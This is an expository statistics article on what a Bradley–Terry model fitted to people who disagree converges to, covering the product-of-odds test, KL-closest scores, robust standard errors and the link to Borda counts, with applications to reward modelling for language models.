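# What a Bradley–Terry model converges to when one score is fitted to people who disagree

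## What does it mean to fit one score per option to people who disagree?

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model of choices between two options. It gives every option a single number, its score s(a), and makes the probability of choosing a over b depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(a over b) = σ(s(a) − s(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any real number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and 2 gives about 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the differences, so the scores have no natural zero.

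The model is easier to reason about in odds. An event with probability p has odds p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. Under the model, the odds of a over b equal e^(s(a) − s(b)), so their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is s(a) − s(b).

Ernst Zermelo worked out the model in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists later uses that range from college sports and journal citations to wine tasting and the choice of fonts. Operators of public leaderboards fit it to visitors' votes between two chatbots' answers. Developers of language models use it to train reward models, learned functions that score responses to a prompt. Annotators mark the better of two responses, the developers fit scores to those marks, and the scores then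 guide further training of the language model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) emphasizes that a single network has to produce the scores for all prompts and responses, whereas a tournament statistician has a separate score for each player that can be set freely. The tournament case comes first here because it is simpler and already contains the difficulty.

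Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. In chess it is fairly clear what the probabilities stand for, since the stronger player sometimes loses, but with pooled human choices it is less clear. Suppose 60% of the recorded choices between a and b went to a. Every person might waver and pick a six times in ten, or six people in ten might always pick a while the other four never do. For this one pair, the two records look the same once the names are removed. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that reward modelling usually assumes the first explanation, treating conflicting labels as noisy observations of a common truth and annotators as interchangeable. Whether that assumption is harmless depends on what happens when one set of scores has to fit all the pairs at once.

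### Types, hidden context and the two kinds of chooser

Divide the population into types. A type is a group of people who share one utility function, that is, one assignment of numbers to options according to how much they value them. Type k has utility function u_k and makes up a share q_k of the population. The population choice probability p(a,b), the probability that a randomly drawn person chooses a over b, is then a weighted average over types:

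p(a,b) = Σ_k q_k · P_k(a over b).

The variable k affects the choice but is not an input to the fitted model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call any such variable hidden context. The obvious example is the annotator's identity. Others are the instruction the annotator was following (pick the more helpful response, or pick the less harmful one) and, in their example of a chatbot for college applicants, the customer's income.

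The probabilities being averaged depend on how people choose. Siththaranjan and colleagues mostly consider people who always choose the option with the higher utility, so P_k(a over b) is 1 if u_k(a) > u_k(b), 0 if u_k(a) < u_k(b), and 1/2 if they are equal. Such data depend only on the order of each person's utilities, not on their sizes. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) instead assume that choices are noisy. Each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model, with P_k(a over b) = σ(u_k(a) − u_k(b)), so a person who barely prefers a will often pick b.

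Noise can itself count as hidden context, so the line between the two is not firm. Suppose everyone shares the same underlying utilities, but each person adds a random term to each option and always chooses the option with the higher total. If the random terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve common in the statistics of extremes), the population choice probabilities are exactly σ of the differences in the shared utilities. So a population can disagree a good deal and still fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, provided the disagreement has the right pattern. The Gumbel construction requires that a person's quirks about one option carry no information about their quirks about another. Tastes are seldom like that, because someone who dislikes one long-winded answer will probably dislike another.

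The comparison weight w(a,b), a property of the data rather than the people, is the share of comparisons that are between a and b, whichever option won. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call w the "comparison distribution". Doubling the number of questions about a and b changes w but not p, provided that the people who answer are a random sample of the population for every pair. If only experts compared b with c, the data for that pair would reflect only the experts' p(b,c).

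### Three options and three types

A small example shows the problem and will be used throughout. It comes from a proof in the appendix of a paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues. They assign specific utilities to the options, but the people in the example always choose the option with the higher utility, so their rankings alone determine every choice.

| Share of population | Ranking | a or b? | a or c? | b or c? |
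|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | a, b, c | a | a | b |
| 30% | b, c, a | b | c | b |
| 10% | c, b, a | b | c | c |

Adding up the shares in each column gives the population choice probabilities. Only the 60% group picks a over either b or c, so p(a,b) = p(a,c) = 0.6. The 60% and 30% groups both pick b over c, so p(b,c) = 0.9.

Majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and a to c, so there is no cycle. One might expect three scores in the order a, b, c to fit these preferences.

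They cannot, and neither can any other three scores. The odds are 1.5 for a over b, 9 for b over c and 1.5 for a over c. Three scores have only two independent differences, so matching any two of the pairs fixes the prediction for the remaining one:

| Pairs matched exactly | Remaining pair | Model's prediction | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| a–b and b–c | a over c | 93% | 60% |
| a–b and a–c | b over c | 50% | 90% |
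| a–c and b–c | a over b | 14% | 60% |

These are large errors. In the last row the prediction even has the wrong option winning.

### The product-of-odds test

Behind the table is a general condition. Under the model the odds of a over b are e^(s(a) − s(b)) and the odds of b over c are e^(s(b) − s(c)). Multiply them and s(b) cancels, leaving e^(s(a) − s(c)), which is the odds of a over c. Hence for any three options

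odds(a over b) × odds(b over c) = odds(a over c).

In the example the left side is 1.5 × 9 = 13.5 and the right side is 1.5.

The converse also holds, as long as all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. If the condition holds for every three options, we can construct the scores by setting the score of one option, c, to 0 and giving every other option a score equal to its log-odds against c. These scores match every comparison with c by construction, and the condition guarantees that they match all the others. So one set of scores reproduces all the choice probabilities if and only if the odds multiply in this way. Hamilton and colleagues trace this route to the model to a 1955 paper by Good and call the property transitivity of odds. Pukdee and colleagues prove an equivalent statement, in which the odds of a over b must equal h(a)/h(b) for some positive function h of the options.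 The score is the logarithm of h.

Hamilton and colleagues also give a version with no odds in it, which I find the easiest to picture.

 Draw three people at random and put one question to each: a or b, b or c, c or a. In the example the answers go round in the circle "a over b, b over c, c over a" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.216. They go round the opposite way with probability 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.024. The Bradley–Terry model requires the two circles to be equally likely, and here one is nine times as likely as the other. (The circles arise because three different people answer. No single person in the example has circular preferences.)

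The factor of nine comes from the rankings. Each person ranks a either above both b and c or below both, so b and c each beat a 40% of the time. In a model with one score per option, two options that do equally well against a must have equal scores, so a direct comparison between them must come out even. The actual comparison comes out nine to one, because almost everyone agrees on which of b and c is better, whatever they think of a.

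*Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) measures the size of the failure as the distance, in log-odds, between the true probability for a pair and the one that the other two pairs imply. For a and c, that distance is ln 13.5 − ln 1.5, or about 2.2. A score difference of 2.2 is enough to raise an option's chance of winning from 50% to 90%.

The condition is harder to meet with more options. Ten options have 45 pairs but only 9 independent score differences, and a hundred options have 4,950 pairs but only 99. However, the condition applies only to pairs that somebody compares. If nobody in the example had compared a with c, scores could match the other two pairs exactly, and we couldn't tell from the data that the implied 93% for a over c is wrong.

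### Noisy choosers and more data

People who never waver are an extreme case, and one might hope that realistic noise repairs the fit. It makes the misfit smaller. Keep the same three types and shares, but let each type follow its own Bradley–Terry model, with odds of 3 between neighbours in its ranking and so odds of 9 between its top and bottom options. Each type now passes the test by itself. For the whole population, averaging gives

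- p(a,b) = 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.505
- p(b,c) = 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.700
- p(a,c) = 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.625

The odds of a over b times the odds of b over c is about 2.38, while the odds of a over c are about 1.67. Scores that match a–b and b–c would predict 70% for a over c, but the actual figure is 62.5%, a much smaller error than before. The error arises because pooling people averages their probabilities, while the model needs log-odds to add up. Since σ is nonlinear, the log-odds of the averaged probabilities need not add up, even when each group's log-odds do.

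A similar problem arises when people choose among more than two options. The Bradley–Terry model extended to such choices keeps the odds between two items constant whatever else is on offer, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) gives an example with two groups that each satisfy IIA, with odds of a to b fixed at 2:3 in the first and 9:1 in the second. In an equal mixture of the groups, the odds of a to b are about 0.8 when the third item is c, because most of the second group choose c, and 2.75 when it is d, because half of the first group choose d. Economists' standard response is the mixed logit model, which *logitr* (2022) describes as a weighted average of ordinary choice probabilities over people with different tastes.

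Some mixtures of people who disagree pass the pairwise test, so a pass should not be treated as evidence of agreement. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) considers a population of half dog lovers and half cat lovers, and three messages that guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If people toss a coin between the two words for a cat, every pair splits evenly (odds of 1), and three equal scores fit the pairwise data perfectly even though the population is evenly divided between dogs and cats. The equal scores are wrong for a three-way choice, where they give "dog" a one-third share although half the people would pick it.

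Shen and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an "irreducible error" when the population is a mixture. This error is different from a failure of the odds test, because it is measured against a predictor that is given each labeller's group. The equal scores for "dog" and "cat" do badly by that benchmark, since knowing the group would make the choice predictable. But the same scores exactly match the population's choice probabilities, which are all that can be learned from anonymous data.

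If a population fails the odds test, collecting more data does not make the scores fit. An observed frequency typically lands within about 5 percentage points of the true 60% with 100 comparisons per pair, and within about 0.05 points with a million. Chance variation might hide the problem in a small sample, but as the sample grows, the frequencies converge to 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, which no scores can match. The fitting procedure still returns one score each for a, b and c, and the predictions from those scores must be wrong for at least one pair.

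## Which scores does the fit approach as the data grow?

In a small sample, the fitted scores depend partly on chance. As the number of comparisons grows, the scores converge to a single compromise between the pairs that p and w determine.

### From log loss to KL divergence

Fitting programs usually minimise a loss instead of maximising a probability. When somebody picks a over b, the log loss is −ln σ(s(a) − s(b)), the negative logarithm of the model's probability for that choice. A choice with a predicted probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11, and one with 10% has a loss of 2.30. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the scores that minimise the average loss also maximise the probability of the whole dataset.

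Suppose each comparison is an independent draw: chance selects the pair a and b with probability w(a,b), and a randomly drawn person answers. For any fixed scores, the average loss then approaches its expected value as the data grow. Write d for s(a) − s(b). A share w(a,b) of the comparisons concerns this pair, and a wins a fraction p(a,b) of them, so the expected loss is

L(s) = Σ w(a,b) · [−p(a,b) ln σ(d) − (1 − p(a,b)) ln(1 − σ(d))],

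with one term for each pair. The next step is to split off the part of the loss that the scores can't change. Since −p ln σ(d) equals −p ln p + p ln(p/σ(d)), and the same trick works on the other half of the bracket,

L(s) = Σ w(a,b) · H(p(a,b)) + Σ w(a,b) · KL(p(a,b) ‖ σ(d)).

Here H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of the choice, which is the average loss of a forecaster who knows p exactly but doesn't know who will answer. KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the KL divergence between Bernoulli (yes-or-no) distributions with probabilities p and q. It is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. It equals 0 when q = p and is positive otherwise.

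The entropy term does not depend on the scores, so the scores that minimise the expected loss are those that minimise the weighted KL divergence. These are the pseudo-true scores.

KL divergence can differ between prediction errors of the same size. If 90% of people choose b over c, predictions of 99% and 81% are both off by nine percentage points, but the first has a divergence of 0.144 nats and the second 0.031. The 99% prediction has the larger divergence because it assigns a probability of only 1% to an outcome that occurs 10% of the time.

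None of this is specific to preferences. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that under fairly mild conditions, the maximum-likelihood fit of a wrong model converges to the member of the model family with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. This limit may or may not be the quantity the analyst wanted.

Pukdee and colleagues prove the version for preference data as Theorem 5.2 of their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their theorem allows the choice to depend on a prompt. Beyond the general result, it shows that the fit is closest at the level of each pair's win probabilities. A Bradley–Terry model predicts who wins a comparison, not which pairs people compare, so the frequencies of the pairs act only as weights. The theorem also covers scores from a neural network, where the limit is the closest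 fit that the network can represent. It describes the scores that minimise the training loss, but doesn't establish that a particular training run will reach them.

### When the closest scores exist and are unique

The second derivative of a pair's term with respect to d is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which is positive whatever p is. The total loss is therefore convex, and it is flat only along changes of the scores that leave d unchanged for every compared pair, so the minimizing scores are unique up to such changes. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) writes the same fact as a matrix of second derivatives, with one positive contribution from each compared pair.

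If comparisons link all the options, directly or through chains, the loss is flat only in the direction that adds the same constant to every score. If the options fall into two groups and nobody compares across them, adding a constant to the scores of just one group also leaves the loss unchanged.

The loss may also have no minimum. Suppose everybody put c last. Lowering s(c) would always raise the predicted chance that c loses, from 99% to 99.9% and so on, and the loss would approach a lower limit that no finite scores reach. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) state in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that a finite and unique fit exists if and only if, for every way of dividing the options into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

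Disagreement helps keep the scores finite. If every compared pair has some people on each side, the comparisons only need to link all the items, directly or through other items. The scores can also be finite when everyone agrees about one pair. If everyone in the running example preferred b to c, the scores would remain finite because c sometimes beats a and a sometimes beats b.

A sample can break the condition even when the population meets it. With five comparisons per pair in the running example, c loses all ten of its comparisons in about 5% of samples (0.6⁵ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.046). The fitting program then either reports an error or stops at an arbitrarily low score for c.

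The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the average loss, such as λ times the sum of the squared scores. The penalised loss always has a unique minimum, where the scores average zero, so the penalty also fixes the arbitrary constant. A Bayesian prior that favours scores near zero works in much the same way. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) recommends priors for this purpose when comparisons are few or poorly linked.

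But the penalty can move the limit if it is added to the average loss with a constant λ, whereas the effect of a fixed prior vanishes as data accumulate. In the running example with equal weights on the three pairs, λ = 0.01 moves the limiting scores of a, b and c from (1.03, 1.17, 0) to (0.93, 1.06, 0), with both sets shifted so that c has score 0.

### Predicted wins equal actual wins

At the minimum, a small change in any single score leaves the loss unchanged to first order. The derivative of a pair's term with respect to d is simply σ(d) − p(a,b), the prediction minus the truth. The score s(a) appears in every pair that contains a, so setting its derivative to zero gives

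Σ_b w(a,b) · σ(s(a) − s(b)) = Σ_b w(a,b) · p(a,b), for every option a.

The right-hand side is a's win total, the share of all comparisons that a wins. The left-hand side is the win total that the model predicts for a. The pseudo-true scores are the ones that make the two equal for every option.

Zermelo's original method for computing the scores adjusts them until each option's predicted wins match its actual wins. It gives each option a strength e^(s(a)), computes the option's predicted wins, multiplies its strength by the ratio of actual to predicted wins, and repeats. Han and colleagues note that the procedure reaches the maximum-likelihood scores from any starting point if the data meet the condition above, although it can be slow.

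The same kind of matching occurs in other exponential families, a large class of models that includes the normal distribution and logistic regression. *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters* (2012) shows that the closest fit of a wrong model in this class reproduces the true averages of certain summary statistics. For Bradley–Terry, those statistics are the win totals.

Apart from the weights, the condition uses only the population's win totals. Two populations with the same weights and win totals therefore get the same scores, however much they differ on individual pairs. With ten equally compared options, the fitted scores depend on only nine independent combinations of the 45 choice probabilities.

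### The closest scores in the running example

In the earlier example with three options, p(a,b) = 0.6, p(a,c) = 0.6 and p(b,c) = 0.9. If every pair is compared equally often, the win totals without the common weight of one third are 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for a, 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 for b, and 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 for c.

With only three options, the win-total condition nearly solves the problem by itself. Any error in the prediction for a over b has to cancel against the error for a over c, since otherwise a's total would be wrong. The same goes for b and c. So the errors must all have the same size and point the same way round the circle "a over b, b over c, c over a". The true probabilities round this circle are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and the predictions must be 0.6 − t, 0.9 − t and 0.4 − t for some single number t. Bradley–Terry predictions also pass the product-of-odds test, which round a full circle requires

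(0.6 − t)/(0.4 + t) × (0.9 − t)/(0.1 + t) × (0.4 − t)/(0.6 + t) = 1.

The solution is t ≈ 0.136. Converting the predictions back to log-odds gives s(a) ≈ 1.03 and s(b) ≈ 1.17, with s(c) set to 0.

| Pair | True probability | Prediction | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.037 |
| a over c | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.044 |
| b over c | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.062 |

All three predictions are off by 13.6 percentage points, but the predicted totals for a, b and c still match the true ones. For a, the total is 0.464 + 0.736 = 1.2. Starting from equal strengths, Zermelo's method converges to this fit quickly. The first step gives scores of 0.88 for a and 0.96 for b, and the second gives 1.02 and 1.14.

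The average KL divergence is 0.048 nats per comparison, or 4.8 nats over 100 comparisons. In a typical run of that length, the true probabilities make the data about e^4.8, or 120, times as likely as the fitted ones do. The fitted model is still much better than the obvious alternatives.

| Scores of a, b, c | How chosen | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03, 1.17, 0 | Closest fit | 0.048 |
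| 0.41, 0, 0 | Match a–b and a–c exactly | 0.123 |
| 0, 0, 0 | All options equal | 0.136 |
| 2.60, 2.20, 0 | Match a–b and b–c exactly | 0.147 |
| 0.41, 2.20, 0 | Match a–c and b–c exactly | 0.185 |

Scores can match any two of the three pairs exactly, but two of the three ways of doing this fit worse overall than giving every option the same score. A large error on one pair worsens the fit more than smaller errors on all three, so the closest fit spreads the error across them.

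It also puts b slightly above a, although 60% of people prefer a to b, because b has the larger win total (with equal weights, ranking by win total amounts to a Borda count). Consider a different population in which 30% of people rank the options a > b > c, 10% rank them a > c > b, 40% rank them b > a > c, and 20% rank them c > b > a. In this population, 40% prefer a to b, 80% prefer a to c, and 70% prefer b to c. The win totals are still 1.2, 1.3 and 0.5, so the fitted scores are still 1.03, 1.17 and 0. Nobody could therefore tell from the scores alone whether 60% of people prefer a to b or 60% prefer b to a.

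### A test with a known target

Pukdee and colleagues used the same freedom to test their theorem on synthetic data. They drew 16 random vectors, which served as both prompts and responses, and used a small neural network to assign each response a true score between −1 and 1 for each prompt. From these scores they generated one dataset that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

For a second set, they picked circles of three responses, a, b and c, and raised the probabilities of choosing a over b, b over c and c over a by the same small amount. Each response gains against one neighbour what it loses against the other, so the win totals and pseudo-true scores stay the same. However, no scores can now reproduce the choice probabilities. They then trained networks of the same design on both kinds of data, with five random seeds for each sample size.

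| Comparisons | Error in scores, Bradley–Terry data | Error in scores, altered data | Error in probabilities, Bradley–Terry data | Error in probabilities, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 2.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

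The score columns give the root-mean-square distance from the target scores, and the probability columns give the average absolute error of the pairwise predictions. The distance shrinks about as fast on the altered data as on the Bradley–Terry data. In the last row it is smaller on the altered data, but the gap is small relative to the variation between seeds. The error in the probabilities falls more slowly on the altered data and at the end is still more than twice as large as on the Bradley–Terry data.

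That fits the theory, though the table can't show exactly where the error would level off. Part of the 6.6 points is ordinary estimation error, since 2.8 points remain after 131,072 comparisons even on the Bradley–Terry data, where the error could in principle reach zero. The size of the rest depends on how much probability the experimenters chose to move, so it doesn't indicate how large the misfit is in real preference data.

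### A different notion of closest

The fit minimises KL divergence because it uses log loss. A different measure of error gives different scores. For example, one could choose the scores that minimise the sum of squared differences between each pair's log-odds and s(a) − s(b), which are equal under the model, as in ordinary regression. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines a score of this kind for ranking language models. The definition uses the choice probabilities directly, so that analysts can estimate them with any machine-learning method and still obtain valid confidence intervals.

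When every pair counts equally, the least-squares score of an option is its average log-odds against all the options, counting 0 for itself. The log-odds in the running example are 0.41 for a over b, 0.41 for a over c, and 2.20 for b over c. With c at 0, the scores are 1.14 for a and 1.46 for b, compared with 1.03 and 1.17 in the KL fit. The gap between a and b more than doubles, from 0.15 to 0.33. The average KL divergence of the least-squares scores is 0.052 nats, a little above the KL fit's minimum of 0.048.

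The two methods can rank the options differently. If 60% still prefer a to b, but 85% prefer a to c and 99% prefer b to c, then a has the larger win total, 1.45 against 1.39, and comes first in the KL fit. But the log-odds of b over c are 4.6, so b has the larger average log-odds and comes first under least squares. Moving from 98% to 99% adds only 0.01 to a win total but 0.7 to the log-odds. At 100% the log-odds are infinite and the least-squares scores don't exist, but the KL scores still do as long as a chain of wins leads from each option to every other.

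When the Bradley–Terry model holds, both methods recover the same scores and differ only in efficiency. Otherwise, they estimate different quantities. Frauen and colleagues reasonably call their score a Bradley–Terry projection, but it differs from the score approached by a standard Bradley–Terry fit or by minimizing a reward model's training loss.

### What a standard error measures

Scores fitted to a finite sample scatter around the pseudo-true scores, and a standard error estimates how widely. The textbook formula for the variance is A⁻¹/n, where n is the number of comparisons and A is the average curvature of the loss. The data determine the minimum more precisely when the loss curves more sharply around it.

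The formula relies on the model being right, because it assumes that choices vary as much as the model predicts. In the running example, the model predicts that b is chosen over c 76% of the time, which implies a variance of 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.18 for a single choice. The true rate is 90%, which gives a variance of 0.09. White warned that the standard tests are invalid when a model is misspecified, and the same problem affects the standard errors used in those tests.

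The variance can be corrected by measuring the variation instead of assuming it. Each comparison contributes a gradient, which is the direction and strength of its pull on the scores. B is the average, over all comparisons, of each gradient multiplied by its own transpose, and the variance becomes A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n. Course notes from the econometrics software firm Estima give this formula, which statisticians call the sandwich because B sits between two copies of A⁻¹. When the model is right, B equals A and the variance reduces to the textbook formula.

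Robust standard errors can be larger or smaller than the model-based ones. In the running example, with 1,000 independent comparisons per pair and a new person for each comparison, using robust errors raises the standard error of the gap between a and c from 0.058 to 0.062 but lowers that of the gap between b and c from 0.059 to 0.053. *A Pivot-Based Improvement to Sandwich-Based Confidence Intervals* (2015) points out that sandwich intervals have the right coverage only in the limit, and that with few data they may contain the pseudo-true value much less often than their stated confidence level implies.

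#### Labels from the same person

With preference data, the larger danger is usually that answers depend on each other. So far every answer came from a different person. Now suppose that 100 people answer each of the three questions ten times. There are still 1,000 answers per pair, and the ordinary sandwich formula still gives a standard error of about 0.062 for the gap between a and c. But each person in the example always answers a question the same way, so nine of every ten answers are repetitions. The data describe only 100 people, and the group that makes up 60% of the population could easily be 55 or 65 of them by chance.

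The calculation should therefore treat each person, rather than each comparison, as the independent unit. In this method, called clustering by person, the analyst adds up each person's gradients before forming the products that go into B. The standard error of the gap between a and c then becomes 0.26, more than four times the earlier figure, and that of the gap between b and c becomes 0.11, about twice the earlier figure. Estima makes a related adjustment for economic data, where the simple version of B is wrong because the gradients of neighbouring months are correlated.

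Real annotators seldom see the same pair ten times, but they do answer hundreds of questions that the same taste may decide, such as a dislike of long responses. Their labels therefore probably overlap in the same way, though less. Collecting more labels from the same 100 people reduces the error only to a certain level, and getting below that level requires adding new people.

#### What the interval surrounds

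Suppose the analyst has 100,000 comparisons per pair, each from a different person, and analyzes them correctly. The 95% interval for the gap between a and c is then 1.03 ± 0.01. The log-odds of a over c in the population are 0.41, far outside the interval. The interval is still accurate, because it is for the pseudo-true gap, which differs from the population log-odds.

It doesn't measure anyone's utility either. The people in the example choose by rank alone, so multiplying the utilities of the 60% group by ten would not change the scores or the interval.

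As the data grow, a Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over the scores given the data, concentrates around the same pseudo-true scores. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Missing Coefficients* for a related model, in which a person's score for a response is a weighted sum of known quality measures and the weights are unknown. Their proof allows the Bradley–Terry assumption to be false, but it requires independent comparisons, varied enough to identify all the weights, and a prior that rules out no possible values of the weights. They add that when the model is false, where the posterior concentrates depends on which pairs the person compares, as the KL formula implies through w.

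The width of the posterior is less trustworthy than its centre. Müller (2013) explains in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix* that a large-sample posterior under a wrong model centres on the maximum-likelihood estimate, but its variance generally differs from the sandwich variance. For the 100 people with ten answers each, a posterior that treats all the answers as independent would have a standard deviation of about 0.06 for the gap between a and c, but the estimate varies by about 0.26 from one group of 100 people to the next.

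## When does the fitted order match a Borda count?

The pseudo-true scores reproduce every option's win total. When each pair makes up the same share of the data, they also rank the options by win total, which is the order a Borda count would give. In a Borda count, each voter ranks all m options and gives m − 1 points to the top one, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0 for the last.

These points equal pairwise wins, because a voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last, and three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red gets 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 points from its positions. It also has 7 pairwise wins, because it ranks above green on all five lists and above blue on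 two. Blue gets 6 and green 2 by either method.

The Borda score of an option is the probability that a randomly drawn person chooses it over a randomly drawn competitor. Suppose for now that the competitor is equally likely to be any of the m options, including the option itself, and that a comparison of an option with itself counts as half a win. Then

Borda(a) = (1/m) · [1/2 + Σ p(a,b)], where the sum runs over all options b other than a.

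Every option gets the same half point, so Borda scores and win totals give the same order. In the running example, the fitted scores also follow this order.

| Option | Average points by rank | Sum of pairwise shares | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3 | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| a | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| c | 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |

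The pairwise definition also covers people who are indifferent between some options. For this reason, *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* defines the score from majority margins (votes for minus votes against in each pair). It notes that when everyone ranks every option, an option's positional score is half the sum of its margins, plus a constant.

### The theorem and its proof

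Suppose that each option's score can be set freely, that every pair has the same weight, and that finite pseudo-true scores exist. Then for any two options,

s(a) > s(b) if and only if Borda(a) > Borda(b).

The proof starts from the win-total condition. With equal weights, it requires the sum of σ(s(a) − s(b)) over all options b other than a to equal the sum of p(a,b) over the same options. Now add 1/2 to both sides. On the right this is the half win that a gets against itself, and on the left it is σ(s(a) − s(a)) = σ(0). Both sums now run over the full list of options, whichever option a is. Dividing by m gives

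Borda(a) = f(s(a)), where f(t) = E[σ(t − s(z))]

and z is an option drawn uniformly from the list. The function f gives the win rate that the fitted model predicts for an option with score t. Since σ(t − s(z)) rises strictly with t for every z, so does f. And because the same f applies to every option, a higher Borda score must go with a higher fitted score. In the running example, f(1.17) is the average of 0.536, 0.5 and 0.764, which is 0.60, as the table requires for b.

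The argument doesn't depend on how the choice probabilities arose. They could come from noisy individuals, types with opposite tastes, or both.

The fitted order matches the Borda order only if σ rises strictly. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) allows a fitted curve with flat stretches, where a higher score may not bring more predicted wins, and recommends ranking by the model's predicted Borda counts instead of its scores.

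A strictly increasing curve isn't enough to guarantee the Borda order, because the match between predicted and actual win totals comes from the logistic curve in particular. The Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the cumulative normal curve instead, and its maximum-likelihood fit puts extra weight on errors in lopsided pairs. For example, if 59% of people prefer a to b, 76% prefer a to c, and 93% prefer b to c, the win totals are 1.35 for a and 1.34 for b. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore ranks a first, but a Thurstone–Mosteller fit ranks b first.

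### Other competitors and penalties

A language model produces some responses far more often than others, so it is unrealistic to assume that every pair is compared equally often. Halpern and colleagues prove the theorem for any distribution D over the options, as long as the two options in each comparison are drawn independently from D. A developer who samples two responses to the same prompt from the same language model roughly satisfies this condition.

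The weight of a pair is then proportional to D(a)·D(b). Every term in the condition for a contains D(a), so it cancels, and the rest of the proof still holds with z drawn from D. The Borda score must also be computed with z drawn from D. If 60% of the draws in the running example are b, and 20% each are a and c, the Borda scores of a and b become 0.58 and 0.56, and a comes first. When the weights can't be written as such a product, the fitted order may not match any Borda count of this kind, as the section on the choice of pairs explains.

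Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when all pairs have equal weight, the fitted order still matches the Borda count with the L2 penalty of strength λ from the previous section. The penalty adds a multiple of λ·s(a) to the condition for a, so the proof replaces f(t) with f(t) plus a multiple of λt, which is still strictly increasing. The theorem therefore covers populations whose scores exist only with the penalty.

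When D differs between options, the penalty can change the order. Dividing by D(a) leaves a penalty term proportional to λ·s(a)/D(a), which is larger for options that seldom come up. The penalty therefore pulls a rare option's score more strongly towards zero, so a rare good response can end up below a common one with a slightly lower Borda score.

### The theorem fixes the order only

Fitted scores are a nonlinear function of Borda scores, but the relationship is nearly linear in the running example because the differences are moderate and σ is close to a straight line near zero. The Borda scores of b and a differ by 0.1 wins, and their fitted scores differ by 0.15. For a and c, the differences are 0.7 wins and 1.03. In both cases, the fitted gap is about 1.5 times the Borda gap.

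In a large pool where nearly all options have a fitted score of 0, f(t) is almost the same as σ(t), so an option's fitted score is roughly the log-odds of its Borda score. Raising the Borda score from 0.50 to 0.59 adds about 0.36 to the fitted score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 2.40.

The conversion between Borda scores and fitted scores also depends on the other options in the pool. In the pool just described, an option with a Borda score of 0.51 has a fitted score of 0.04. If half of the competitors had fitted scores of 4 and the other half −4, the same Borda score would correspond to a fitted score of about 0.54. When most competitors are far above or far below an option, a small increase in its fitted score wins few extra comparisons, so the same rise in wins requires a larger increase.

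These sizes matter when developers train a language model on the scores. The usual objective rewards high scores but penalises departures from the original model. Its ideal result multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(β·s), where s is the response's score and β sets the strength of training. Halpern and colleagues point out that responses with higher Borda scores therefore gain more in relative terms. The fitted gap determines how much more they gain. With β = 1, the step from 0.50 to 0.59 multiplies a response's relative probability by 1.4, and the step from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies it by 11.

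### From tournaments to mixed labels

Halpern and colleagues trace the identity Borda(a) = f(s(a)) to Zermelo (1929). Bradley and Terry (1952) and Ford (1957) rediscovered it, and Daniels (1969) and Jech (1983) restated it. According to Halpern and colleagues, all of these authors assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the choice probabilities.

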